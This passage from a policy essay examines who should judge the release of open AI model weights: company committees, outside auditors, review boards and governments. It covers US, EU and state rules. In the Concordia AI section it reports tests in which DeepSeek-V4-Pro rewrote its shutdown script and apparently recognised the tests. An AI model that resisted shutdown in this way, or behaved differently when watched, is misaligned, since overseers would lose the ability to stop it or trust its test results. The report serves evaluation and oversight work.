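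OpenAI's directors also learned of the missing approval late. Hagey (2025), in *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI*, recounts that an employee told one of them about it in a corridor after a six-hour board meeting at which nobody had mentioned it. Around the same time, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4. One director, Helen Toner, asked for proof and found that the safety board had approved only one.

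The India test was small and seems to have done little harm. It ran on Microsoft's servers, so Microsoft could have ended it at any time. It took place four years ago, before OpenAI's present committee existed, and involved no published weights. But approval after the fact is worthless for an open-weight release. If an employee uploads the files before the committee approves the release, the committee can only hold an inquiry.

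### Making an internal verdict more credible

The India case suggests a simple precaution. A company can store the final weights so that nobody can send them outside without a digital key held by the committee's chair. The committee would then have to act before any release, and bypassing the committee would take deliberate effort. Employees should also have a direct way to reach the committee's members, so that directors don't have to depend on a chance meeting in a corridor.

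The committee should set its standard before it sees the test results. Otherwise its members will choose the standard already knowing which choice would allow the launch. For each risk area, DeepSeek could write down where the red line is, how much margin it wants and what kind of attacker its testers will imitate. It could publish most of this without helping anyone build a weapon.

At least one committee member should be able to refuse a release without fear. DeepSeek could most simply arrange this by adding two or three outside experts with fixed terms and requiring at least one of them to agree before it publishes an L2 or L3 model. The product team could still attend and explain the effects of a delay, but it shouldn't vote. OpenAI's directors already have more independence than this, and openness is the greater need for them. They could publish a yearly count of the releases they reviewed,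 delayed and refused, leaving out commercial details.

DeepSeek's model cards accompany its releases, so outsiders may first read the reasons for publishing when the weights are already public. The company could instead put a new model on its hosted service, publish the committee's reasoning, and wait two weeks before releasing the weights. During those two weeks, an outside researcher could use the API to check some of the results, and a virologist could point out a mistake while DeepSeek could still act on it. Moonshot waited eleven days before releasing Kimi K3's weights and lost little by it.

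A company can also rewrite its own policy whenever it likes, even in the week before a launch. It could promise to give 90 days' public notice of any change that makes publication easier, and to apply the old rules to any model it has already begun testing. But it could withdraw that promise too, unless the promise was made in a contract or to a public official with the power to enforce it.

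## Outside auditors and review boards as the judge

A developer can make its safety finding more credible by bringing in people it doesn't employ, but how much more credible depends largely on what it asks them to do. Suppose the company that built Heron, the invented model from the comparison of release rules, wants to publish its weights. A tester measures what Heron can do, and might find that beginners using a version without refusals complete six of the ten steps in a safe stand-in for making a virus. An auditor checks the company's process, including whether the tester had the version the company plans to publish and whether anyone looked into the odd results. A review board decides whether six steps is too many for the weights to be published.

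Most outsiders now work as testers or auditors, and the developer decides whether to release the model. Four organisations tested Inkling, but Thinking Machines Lab made the decision to publish it. 程 reports that under DeepSeek's December policy, the model card will summarise any outside results, while a committee of DeepSeek's own staff approves the riskier releases. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that even an American proposal for compulsory testing before release would not let the evaluator block a release.

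### The 2022 proposal for a review board

In May 2022, Liang, Bommasani and two other Stanford researchers proposed a board with a more direct role in decisions to release foundation models, which are large models that people can adapt to many tasks. Their paper, *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, argued that developers should not each set their own release policy, because one company's mistake could hurt everybody.

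A developer would announce which models it was willing to share. A researcher would then send the board a two- or three-page proposal explaining what she wanted to study, what access she needed and how she would handle the risks. At least three board members, one of them from the developer, would review it. The chairs would recommend approving, rejecting or deferring the request. The developer would make the final decision and could ignore the recommendation, but others would be able to see that it had.

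The board's members would come from universities, industry and civil society. Liang and colleagues thought the public would rightly distrust the board if developers dominated it, but that without any developers it might become unrealistic and get little done.

This board would have decided whether, for example, a linguist could have a copy of one model to study its biases, but never whether to publish a model's weights to the world. Liang and colleagues hoped that general norms would emerge from many such decisions, much as judges build up law from cases.

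Developers did not adopt the idea. Stanford HAI's *Percy Liang on the Center for Research on Foundation Models* describes Liang's centre as concentrating on benchmarks soon after the proposal. The following year Meta itself chose which researchers could have LLaMA, and the weights leaked. A board might have approved the same people, but Liang and colleagues had also pointed out that researchers can work on weights inside an environment the developer controls. That would have made a leak much less likely.

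The board probably failed to attract companies because it offered them little. They would have gained advice and some protection from blame if a release went wrong, but they would have had to accept delays and public disagreement with their decisions.

### A standards body paid for by the industry

By July 2026 the heads of the leading laboratories were asking for stronger measures. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reports that Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release, and wanted bodies that could limit access to dangerous ones.

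Hassabis gave the most detailed plan in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He would model an American standards body on FINRA, the private organisation that polices US stockbrokers under a federal regulator's supervision. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, and the industry would provide most of its funding. At first, developers would voluntarily submit frontier models to the body for testing, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States.

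Hassabis says the rules could cover open and closed models from any country. But he defines a frontier model by its scores on a set of benchmarks, which the body would update as AI improves, and he exempts models that score below the threshold. If the threshold rises with the best closed models, an open model could escape testing even though it matches a closed model that had to pass six months earlier. To prevent this, the body would need a second, fixed threshold for dangerous abilities.

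Kahn's *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis's plan for an AI watchdog won support from Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and even from David Sacks, who preferred it to direct government regulation. Hassabis hoped to have the watchdog running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026).

FINRA's record is not very encouraging. Kahn recounts that FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" and labelled none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG counted at least 13 that qualified, though it works with law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding fault. A former head of enforcement at FINRA said its fines were so low that some large firms found it cheaper to pay them than to comply.

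Still, a single compulsory body has the advantage that a developer whose model fails can't switch to a more lenient reviewer, as it could with an auditor it hires. Yoshua Bengio, who supports the aim, wants a clear timetable for making the tests mandatory, and independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

### The bird flu papers

Biologists have already had to decide whether experts should withhold dangerous knowledge. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but rarely spread between people. Fouchier sent his paper to the journal Science, and Kawaoka his to Nature.

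The US government asked for advice from the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside scientists and security experts. In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the work. The board couldn't enforce this, but both journals delayed publication.

The compromise soon proved hard to carry out, because scientists who watch for dangerous flu strains wanted to know the mutations and nobody had a workable system for giving the full papers to them alone. In February 2012 a group made up largely of flu researchers met at the World Health Organization and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay. At the end of March the board examined revised versions and reversed itself, backing Kawaoka's paper unanimously and Fouchier's by 12 votes to 6. Fouchier had by then made clear that the ferrets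 that caught his virus through the air had not died of it, and most members now thought the details would help surveillance more than they would help an attacker. Both papers were in print by the end of June.

The epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, one of the six who voted against, complained that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to produce that result. Officials at the National Institutes of Health, which had funded both studies and ran the board, rejected the charge. Whoever was right, a board's independence depends partly on who sets its agenda and picks the experts who brief it.

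The board could change its mind because it had first decided to hold the details back. If it had approved publication first and found a problem in March, it would have been too late to withhold them. A board for model weights would have the same reason to refuse first and reconsider later.

### How weights differ from a paper

The flu board's members could read both papers in full, but a board for weights would have to depend on testers, because nobody can find a dangerous ability by reading a trillion numbers. The board would miss whatever the testers missed. It would also need more time, because a proper worst-case test involves weeks of hostile training.

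The board could also ask the journals to cut a few paragraphs. The closest equivalents for a model are filtering its training data and deleting a module that holds knowledge of one subject, but both are much less exact. For most models, a board would have to approve or refuse the weights as a whole.

A harmful model can help an amateur more than a harmful paper can. Someone who wanted to repeat Fouchier's work from his paper needed a laboratory, ferrets and years of training. A model can answer an amateur's questions, and in hacking it can do much of the work itself.

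However, refusing to publish weights deprives the public of less than withholding the flu papers would have. A developer can still offer the model through a hosted service, or give vetted researchers a more permissive version of it. The flu board lacked a similar system. Weights are also easier to keep secret than the flu findings were. Fouchier had described his main result at a conference in Malta before the board saw his paper, and an expert could learn a good deal from that. A company that announces its model's test scores reveals almost nothing that would help someone rebuild it.

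### The White House Accord

The closest thing the United States has to a national system of outside auditing is a voluntary promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. President Trump and executives from six companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX.

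The four layers of control in the table come from Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The dates come from a December meeting with the White House, reported in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, and 中财网 (2026), *特朗普AI任务组设年底大限 六巨头须聘外部审计师*.

| Layer | Task | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including hacking, biological and chemical risks | Minimum standards by the end of January 2027 |
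| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | In place by 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hired by 31 December 2026 |
| Independent committee of the board | Receive reports from the teams and auditors, and make sure that staff fix problems | Reviews in January 2027 |

The accord creates no new legal requirements, and a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. The companies have some reason to keep their word, because the same administration forced Anthropic to cut off foreign users in June, but such pressure depends on what officials want at the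 time.

None of the four layers sets a rule for when a company must keep a model's weights private. The external auditor checks whether the company's controls work. A company with excellent controls could learn how dangerous its model was, report this accurately to its directors, and still publish the weights. The directors' committee has to make sure that staff fix problems, which might include delaying a release, but the accord doesn't require the committee to approve each release.

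Its first layer also fits open weights badly. Meta can monitor Muse Spark 1.1 on its own servers, but if it publishes the weights of version 1.2 as planned, it won't be able to monitor that model on other people's machines. An auditor could conclude that publication breaks the promise to monitor a model in deployment, or that the promise ends once the weights are online. The January standards could settle this by requiring a worst-case test and the committee's approval before a company publishes weights. Even then, they would not cover DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, which publish the strongest open models, because those companies did not sign.

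### Concordia AI's test of DeepSeek-V4-Pro

DeepSeek has already paid for an outside evaluation that contains much more about open weights. Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) covers hacking, biology, chemistry, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It compares the model with its April predecessor and with GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

V4-Pro's dangerous abilities were weaker than those of the best open and closed models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit software flaws but could not complete an attack on a live target by itself. In biology, it outscored human experts on some tests and could help with laboratory problems.

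The service's safeguards reduced the share of relevant cases in which V4-Pro rewrote its shutdown script from 40% to 12%. A company that runs the model on its own machines doesn't get this protection unless it adds its own safeguards. Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) presents this as a warning for businesses that prefer to host their own models.

The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain because Concordia AI found that the model often recognized it was in a shutdown test. This may have made it behave better, or it may have played along with a scenario it took to be fiction. The general finding has some support from elsewhere. A month earlier, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reported that a Chinese safety group had also found that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down.

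The guardrails also helped against deliberate misuse. When testers kept adapting their attempts to get around the model's safeguards, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. The guardrails restored 18 to 47 of those points, with the largest gain in biology.

Because V4-Pro is less capable than its rivals, DeepSeek's December policy would probably place it at L1, where publishing the weights needs no committee vote. But Concordia warns that a less capable model can still be riskier to deploy if its safeguards are weak.

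Concordia's evaluation could hardly have been used to decide whether to release the model. DeepSeek usually puts a date in its version names, and if 0813 means 13 August, the report came out more than three months after the version it tested. Concordia offers its results as evidence for developers and policymakers and does not rule on whether DeepSeek should publish the model's weights.

### Who pays and who chooses

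DeepSeek paid Concordia a fee agreed in advance, so the payment did not depend on the results. Concordia says that it designed and ran the tests itself and that DeepSeek did not review, change or veto the findings. These are good terms, and the unflattering shutdown result suggests they protected the audit's independence.

They don't remove the hope of being hired again. Concordia also offers consulting, and it wrote its framework for open-weight risk with Z.ai, which makes one of the models in the comparison. This shows how few organisations do this work and how often they will meet the same companies, though it isn't evidence of bias. Accountants learned the danger of such ties from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. The year before, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Congress then banned auditors from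 selling most kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit, and made a committee of each company's independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor. Companies that signed the accord could adopt both rules before they hire their auditors this month.

A stronger remedy is to stop the company from choosing its auditor. The economist Esther Duflo and three colleagues tried this with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat from 2009. Factories there normally hired and paid their own auditors, who reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors by lot, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent a second team to repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

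AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and a body such as the one Hassabis proposes could assign the testers. This would probably achieve less than it did in the experiment, because a second team can remeasure smoke more easily than it can check a judgement about viruses. Choosing testers by lottery also does little good if only two or three organisations can run the tests.

### Access and the right to publish

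Concordia used black-box access, meaning it sent requests through an API and read the answers. It checked its records for refusals that might have hidden an ability, but testers with only this access can't retrain the model as an attacker with the weights could. For a decision about open weights, the developer should let outsiders fine-tune a version of the model without its refusals, on the developer's machines so that nothing leaks. An auditor needs internal material, such as test records, the tests that staff cancelled and staff messages arguing about the results. Amodei has promised outside evaluators access like that of Anthropic's employees, which would cover much of this.

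Outsiders also need the right to publish what they find. Otherwise a developer can hire several testers and show the public only the most favorable report. Suppose each of three testers has an independent one in five chance of missing a real danger. A developer that can choose among their reports has a 49% chance of getting at least one clean report. If all three must pass the model, the chance that they all miss the danger is under 1%. That figure depends on the testers working separately, because testers who use the same questions will tend to miss the same things. Requiring all three to pass a model also blocks more harmless models. If each tester wrongly fails one in ten, the three together will block 27%.

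The contract could give the developer a few weeks to object to publishing details that would help an attacker, but not to publishing the conclusion. It should also let the tester announce that the developer ended the work early.

A developer can give a private board real power over its weights. It could let the board, rather than its own committee, hold the digital key to the final weights, and sign a contract that lets the board refuse release for any reason connected with safety. The developer could not then overrule the board in the week of a launch. But it could decline to renew the contract before the next model, and companies that feared a strict board would have less reason to sign.

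## Governments as the judge

Unlike a private review board, a government can bind every company in its territory and punish those that disobey. It is therefore the only judge that could keep a model's weights private when the developer is determined to publish them, though many people don't want it to have that power.

### What a government brings to the decision

An intelligence agency may know which terrorist group is trying to recruit a virologist, or which power companies still run software with a dangerous flaw. DeepSeek's committee can only guess at these facts when it estimates how much harm a model might do. Governments can also test models on secret material. Only people who already know how to build a nuclear weapon can write good test questions about building one, and most of them work for a government.

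A government also has a stronger reason than a developer to consider all the harm a mistake could cause. A developer can't lose more than it is worth, but a government would have to deal with all the damage within its borders, and voters could blame it.

Somebody also has to decide how much risk is acceptable, and technical skill alone can't answer that. Citizens can reasonably want the people they elected to decide whether cheaper software is worth a small chance of an epidemic. But elections are a weak check on any one decision about a model, because voters choose a government on dozens of issues, and people abroad, who would also be affected by the published weights, have no vote.

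### What can go wrong

Officials have a reason to delay or refuse approval. They can expect a public inquiry if criminals use a model they approved in an attack, but nobody holds an inquiry into a medical discovery that researchers failed to make because a model stayed private. Political pressure can also push officials to approve a model, for example when a president wants to beat China in AI and the model comes from a friendly company.

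Governments will struggle to hire enough people who can run a worst-case test, because AI companies want the same people and pay more. Officials may then rely on the leading companies for staff, tools and advice about thresholds. That can favour large firms even without lobbying, because engineers who have only worked on closed models may write rules that suit closed models.

Security agencies have interests of their own. The National Security Agency (NSA), which has a central role in the American programme, defends government networks but also breaks into foreign ones. It has uses for a model that finds software flaws, and might prefer that few others had one, even if access would make hospitals safer.

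### The American review programme

President Trump created the programme on 2 June 2026 with Executive Order 14409. Less than two weeks earlier, he had declined to sign an earlier version because he feared it would stifle innovation. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, the only substantive change was to cut the government's time with a new model from 90 days to 30.

The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), requires agencies to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking. After consulting other officials, the director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. If those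 partners also need time with the model, the public could wait longer than 30 days.

The classified test covers only hacking, although the case for keeping weights private rests mostly on biological weapons. The government's testers at CAISI examine biological and chemical risks under separate voluntary agreements with developers, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected CAISI to contribute to the new reviews.

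On 4 August officials showed the finished framework to a group of companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft. They did not publish it, and outsiders know about it mainly from leaks, such as those in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework*. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Officials from several agencies conduct the review together. During a review, the developer has to store the model in a high-security environment, log everyone who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

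Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models*, reports two defences of the secrecy: national security, and that the framework is still changing. National security is a good reason to hide the test questions, since a developer could train its model to do badly on them, but a poor reason to hide the procedure. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, makes this distinction, telling Mitchell there is "no good reason to hide how the program works".

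Secrecy also gives an advantage to the companies that officials invited to the preview, because smaller companies can't prepare for a review whose rules only their larger rivals have read. In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition from the left and the right wanted the document published.

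### Why open models were left out

Under the framework, a covered model is a closed model that has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. Axios' sources said the framework doesn't clearly define those abilities or risks. Its text also includes a statement that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release.

The administration has not published its reasons for excluding open models, but observers have suggested two. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen, because it depends on voluntary cooperation. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests that the administration may want more American open models. That would fit the administration's July 2025 AI plan, which, according to Reuters' *White House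 unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025), called for developers to make open models freely available worldwide.

Hoefer's explanation doesn't account for leaving out American open models, whose developers could take part as easily as Anthropic does. The wish for more of these models does explain it, but that is a reason to promote open models in general, not to think that each one is safe. Including them is technically feasible, because an open-weight model is as private as a closed one before its release, and officials could test it in the same secure environment. The review would also matter more for an open model, because officials can still act against a closed model after its launch.

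Open developers disagree about whether the exclusion helps them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reports that some people expect it to spare companies trying to catch up with the leaders. Others fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have the government's approval. For example, a bank's security officer might well choose a reviewed model over an unreviewed one, even if nobody had found anything wrong with the unreviewed model.

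The exclusion may not last. According to Mitchell, officials said at the August meeting that they were considering adding open models. About a week later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include them once they reached frontier-level abilities. The White House had not publicly confirmed the change by early December, and outsiders cannot check because they are not allowed to read the framework. Including open models would still do little about Moonshot or Z.ai while participation is voluntary.

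### What a poor result leads to

The executive order sets no penalty for a poor result. It also rules out using the programme to create a compulsory licence for publishing or releasing a model. Formally, a developer could learn that its model is extremely good at hacking and release it the next day.

Closed developers have reason to doubt that they could. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department issued its directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office, reproduces a letter in which five Democratic senators recount what followed. Anthropic blocked American users too because it could not check nationality quickly. Officials did not disclose their concern at first, and later described it as a narrow way around the models' safeguards. Some trusted partners regained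 access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June.

On the day of that partial restoration, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman said publicly that OpenAI had planned to make it available to everyone. On 8 July the administration agreed to a broad launch, which took place the next day, according to Forlini (2026), *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*.

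The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events amount to licensing without a law behind it. Officials set the standard, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may use a model, and every company remembers what happened to Anthropic. The think tank is close to the Democratic Party, but Nolan reports that Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also calls the programme a "de facto licensing regime". Davis Wright Tremaine had raised the possibility of "soft mandates" in June, before these events.

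The Center for American Progress worries most about favouritism. A president could secretly give one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election, or hold back a model whose maker competes with a company his family has invested in. The think tank doesn't show that either has happened, but a secret process would make such abuse hard to detect. The administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a supply-chain risk.

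"Licensing in all but name" fairly describes how the government treated the two closed models. OpenAI may have agreed willingly, but it did so two weeks after officials had forced its main rival's products offline. The description doesn't fit open models, which officials neither review nor approve.

It isn't clear that officials could use the same threat against open weights. An order would come too late once the weights were online, and American export rules generally exempt technology that its owner has made freely available to the public. Officials might try to stop a company before it publishes, but they would be using a power Congress did not design for that purpose, and the company could sue.

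The senators accept that the government may have had real security concerns in June. They object that nobody could predict what it would do, and they ask for the standards, the legal basis and a way for companies to present evidence and appeal. They warn that unpredictable restrictions drive customers to Chinese models, and note that the share price of one Chinese laboratory on a US trade blacklist roughly doubled after the June directive.

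### The bill blocked in September

Congress could replace this improvisation with a law. In 2024, the NTIA advised the government to compel audits of powerful open-weight models "if appropriate". Two years later, Warner introduced a bill that would have made developers give the NSA a frontier model's weights at least 21 days before release. PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026) puts the fine for violations at no less than $100,000 for each day the model remained available, which could continue indefinitely once the weights were published.

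In September, senators from both parties were negotiating a broader law. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would have imposed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and overridden state AI laws. Two weeks later the talks had stalled, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

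On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass a narrower bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, by unanimous consent. This procedure skips the usual vote but fails if a single senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*), so the result doesn't show how many senators support the bill.

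According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department with the power to set binding technical standards. Frontier developers would have to write safety plans, give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, and report serious incidents. Early access alone would not let the board refuse a release, but if the board made a worst-case test one of its standards, a developer that published a model after it failed the test would be breaking the law.

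The 45 days would be a significant delay for open developers, who are only months behind closed ones. The delay could be shorter if the board worked while the developer finished its own tests.

Cruz said the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he would prefer a role for "independent judges". He has a point, since the same department had cut off Anthropic's models in June without explaining why. He also wanted a federal law to deal with the growing number of state laws. Brian Schatz, a Democrat who sponsored the bill with Warner, asked whether anyone trusted companies approaching the largest stock-market listings in history to regulate themselves.

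The dispute crosses party lines. In the Washington Post that same day, Josh Hawley, a Republican, called for compulsory tests before release, and a bipartisan House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would put a civilian agency in charge. But the White House celebrated a voluntary agreement with the industry that afternoon, and by early December Congress had not passed a law requiring any developer to have a model reviewed.

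### Europe requires a finding but lets the developer make it

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a safety finding before publication. Its rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California and New York have passed narrower laws.

| | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
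|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Yes | Yes, since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| Who has the main safety duties | Developers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and yearly revenue over $500 million | Much the same as in California |
| Main duties around a release | Test the model, reduce its risks and keep records | Publish a safety framework and a summary of the risk assessment | Much the same as in California |
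| Can officials stop a release? | They need not approve it, but can restrict or withdraw a model | No | No |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat |

The Act exempts developers of ordinary open models from some of the paperwork that closed developers must prepare, provided they publish the weights under a genuinely free licence, with information about how the model is built and used. A developer loses this exemption if its model has systemic risk, which roughly means that the model is among the most capable and could do harm on a large scale. It must then meet the same safety duties as a closed developer, including testing the model against attack, reducing the risks it could pose across the EU and reporting serious incidents.

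Developers can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter decides in advance how much risk it will accept. It then tests the model and may release it only if it judges the risks acceptable. Its safeguards must be robust enough for the way it plans to distribute the model, and the code lists fine-tuning attacks among the things they should withstand. A company that took this seriously would test its open weights much as OpenAI tested gpt-oss.

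But the company makes the finding itself. It sends a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, and doesn't have to wait for approval. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, though in some cases the full version can follow up to 15 working days later. This is tolerable for a hosted model, because the office can read the report and demand changes. If the company publishes the weights, thousands of people may have downloaded them before anyone at the office has read the report.

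The Commission has stronger powers than the American government has given itself by law. It can test a model itself or appoint experts to test it, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It is less clear whether the Commission could use these powers before a first release, since the Act mainly covers models that companies put on the European market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that its model will cross the computing threshold. This may be long before release, so officials would at least know which developers to watch.

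The code's effect also depends on which companies sign it. Mistral, which publishes open weights, signed in 2025, while Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the Act, but they can propose other ways to do so. Some may try to avoid the European market. Meta's Llama 4 licence already denied people and companies based in the EU the right to use the model, though anyone there could find a copy.

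The EU could fix the timing problem without creating a licensing office by requiring the developer of an open model with systemic risk to submit its full report 30 days before publishing the weights. The developer would still decide whether to publish, but officials could object in time to affect that decision.

### California and New York require documents

California's SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. The law's definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights triggers these duties. The state's attorney general can sue a company that doesn't follow its framework.

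California's law makes a company's promises harder to break. If Meta's framework committed it to keeping certain weights private, publishing them would be illegal in the state. But Meta could change the framework first. The law requires a company to publish a significant change, with its reasons, within 30 days of making it, so the public might not learn of the weaker rule until the weights were already online. Requiring notice 30 days before the change would put very little burden on an honest developer.

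The fines are also small. If a release would bring a developer $300 million, as in the earlier example, a $1 million penalty won't influence its decision much, although the bad publicity might. Smaller companies have lighter duties. A start-up that trained a frontier model but earned less than $500 million would have to publish some basic facts about the model, but not a catastrophic risk assessment.

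New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after legislators accepted amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law close to California's. The amended law will also create an oversight office in the state's financial regulator, but the office will not approve releases.

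Both states chose to require documents partly because nobody had a reliable test for deciding which models to ban. Published documents help outsiders catch a company that tests too little, but they don't help if a company tests carefully, reports a serious danger and publishes the weights anyway.

### Whether weights are speech

An American law that blocked publication of a model's weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge, and the courts have not decided whether weights count as speech.

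The closest precedents concern computer code. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the government told him he needed an export licence. In 1999 a panel of federal appeal judges ruled for Bernstein, reasoning that programmers use source code to explain ideas to one another, as mathematicians use equations. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before the rehearing. Bernstein's victory did not become binding law, but another appeals court reached a similar conclusion about source code in 2000.

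People who think weights are speech can argue that researchers publish them to share what they have learned, and that other researchers study them to find out how models work. On this view, it shouldn't matter that nobody can read the numbers directly, because the First Amendment protects a recorded song even though nobody can read the numbers in the music file.

People on the other side answer that a music file delivers something a musician wanted to express, while training produces weights that no person wrote or understands. Most people who download a model want to use it, not to learn what its developer thinks. The judges in Bernstein's case were careful not to hold that all software is expressive. Mark and Scher lean towards this side, while Vagle is undecided.

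Even if weights are speech, the government may be able to regulate what they do. In 2001 an appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online. Because the law targeted the program's function, the judges applied a less demanding test than they would have applied to a ban on an idea.

That distinction fits hacking better than biology. A law against publishing a model that can break into networks resembles a law against distributing burglar's tools, because the model carries out the break-in itself. But a model helps someone grow a virus by providing information, so a limit based on that ability looks more like censorship of a subject. A court might still allow the limit, because the government has a much stronger reason to act in biology.

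### Why a permit resembles prior restraint

Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which blocks speech before it is published, because a censor can suppress speech just by delaying a decision, and nobody can judge how dangerous unpublished words would have been. In 1971 the Supreme Court let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, because the government had not justified stopping them. Requiring developers to get a permit before publishing weights would also be a prior restraint, if weights are speech at all.

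The usual alternative is to let people publish and punish them if they break the law. With weights, punishment may come after a catastrophe whose damages no developer could pay. In 1979 a federal judge faced a similar problem when The Progressive magazine planned to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. He blocked publication, reasoning that wrongly allowing it could contribute to nuclear war and would be impossible to correct. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information, and the magazine then published its article.

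Supporters of a permit can cite the judge's reasoning about irreversible mistakes. Opponents can reply that the order achieved little, because the information came out elsewhere and no nuclear war followed. Both arguments apply to open weights. A court would probably want evidence that the particular model was dangerous and that people couldn't already download an equivalent, so a relative standard might survive a legal challenge more easily than a red line.

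### Protections that could answer the objection

The Supreme Court has accepted some systems of prior approval if they protect the speaker. In 1965 it struck down Maryland's film-licensing law and described what an acceptable one would need. Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either allow the film or go to court. There the censor must prove that the film is unlawful, and a judge must promptly make a final decision. In later cases the court also required definite standards, so that officials can't refuse approval to people because they dislike them.

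If Congress applied these ideas to Heron, the invented model from the comparison of release rules, its developer would give a government agency a copy of the model and its own test results. The agency would have 30 days to run a worst-case test against a published standard, such as whether beginners could complete eight of ten steps in a safe stand-in for laboratory work. To stop publication, the agency would have to persuade a judge within another two weeks. The judge could hear the dangerous details in private, with help from an independent expert, and would publish the decision and as much of the reasoning as possible.

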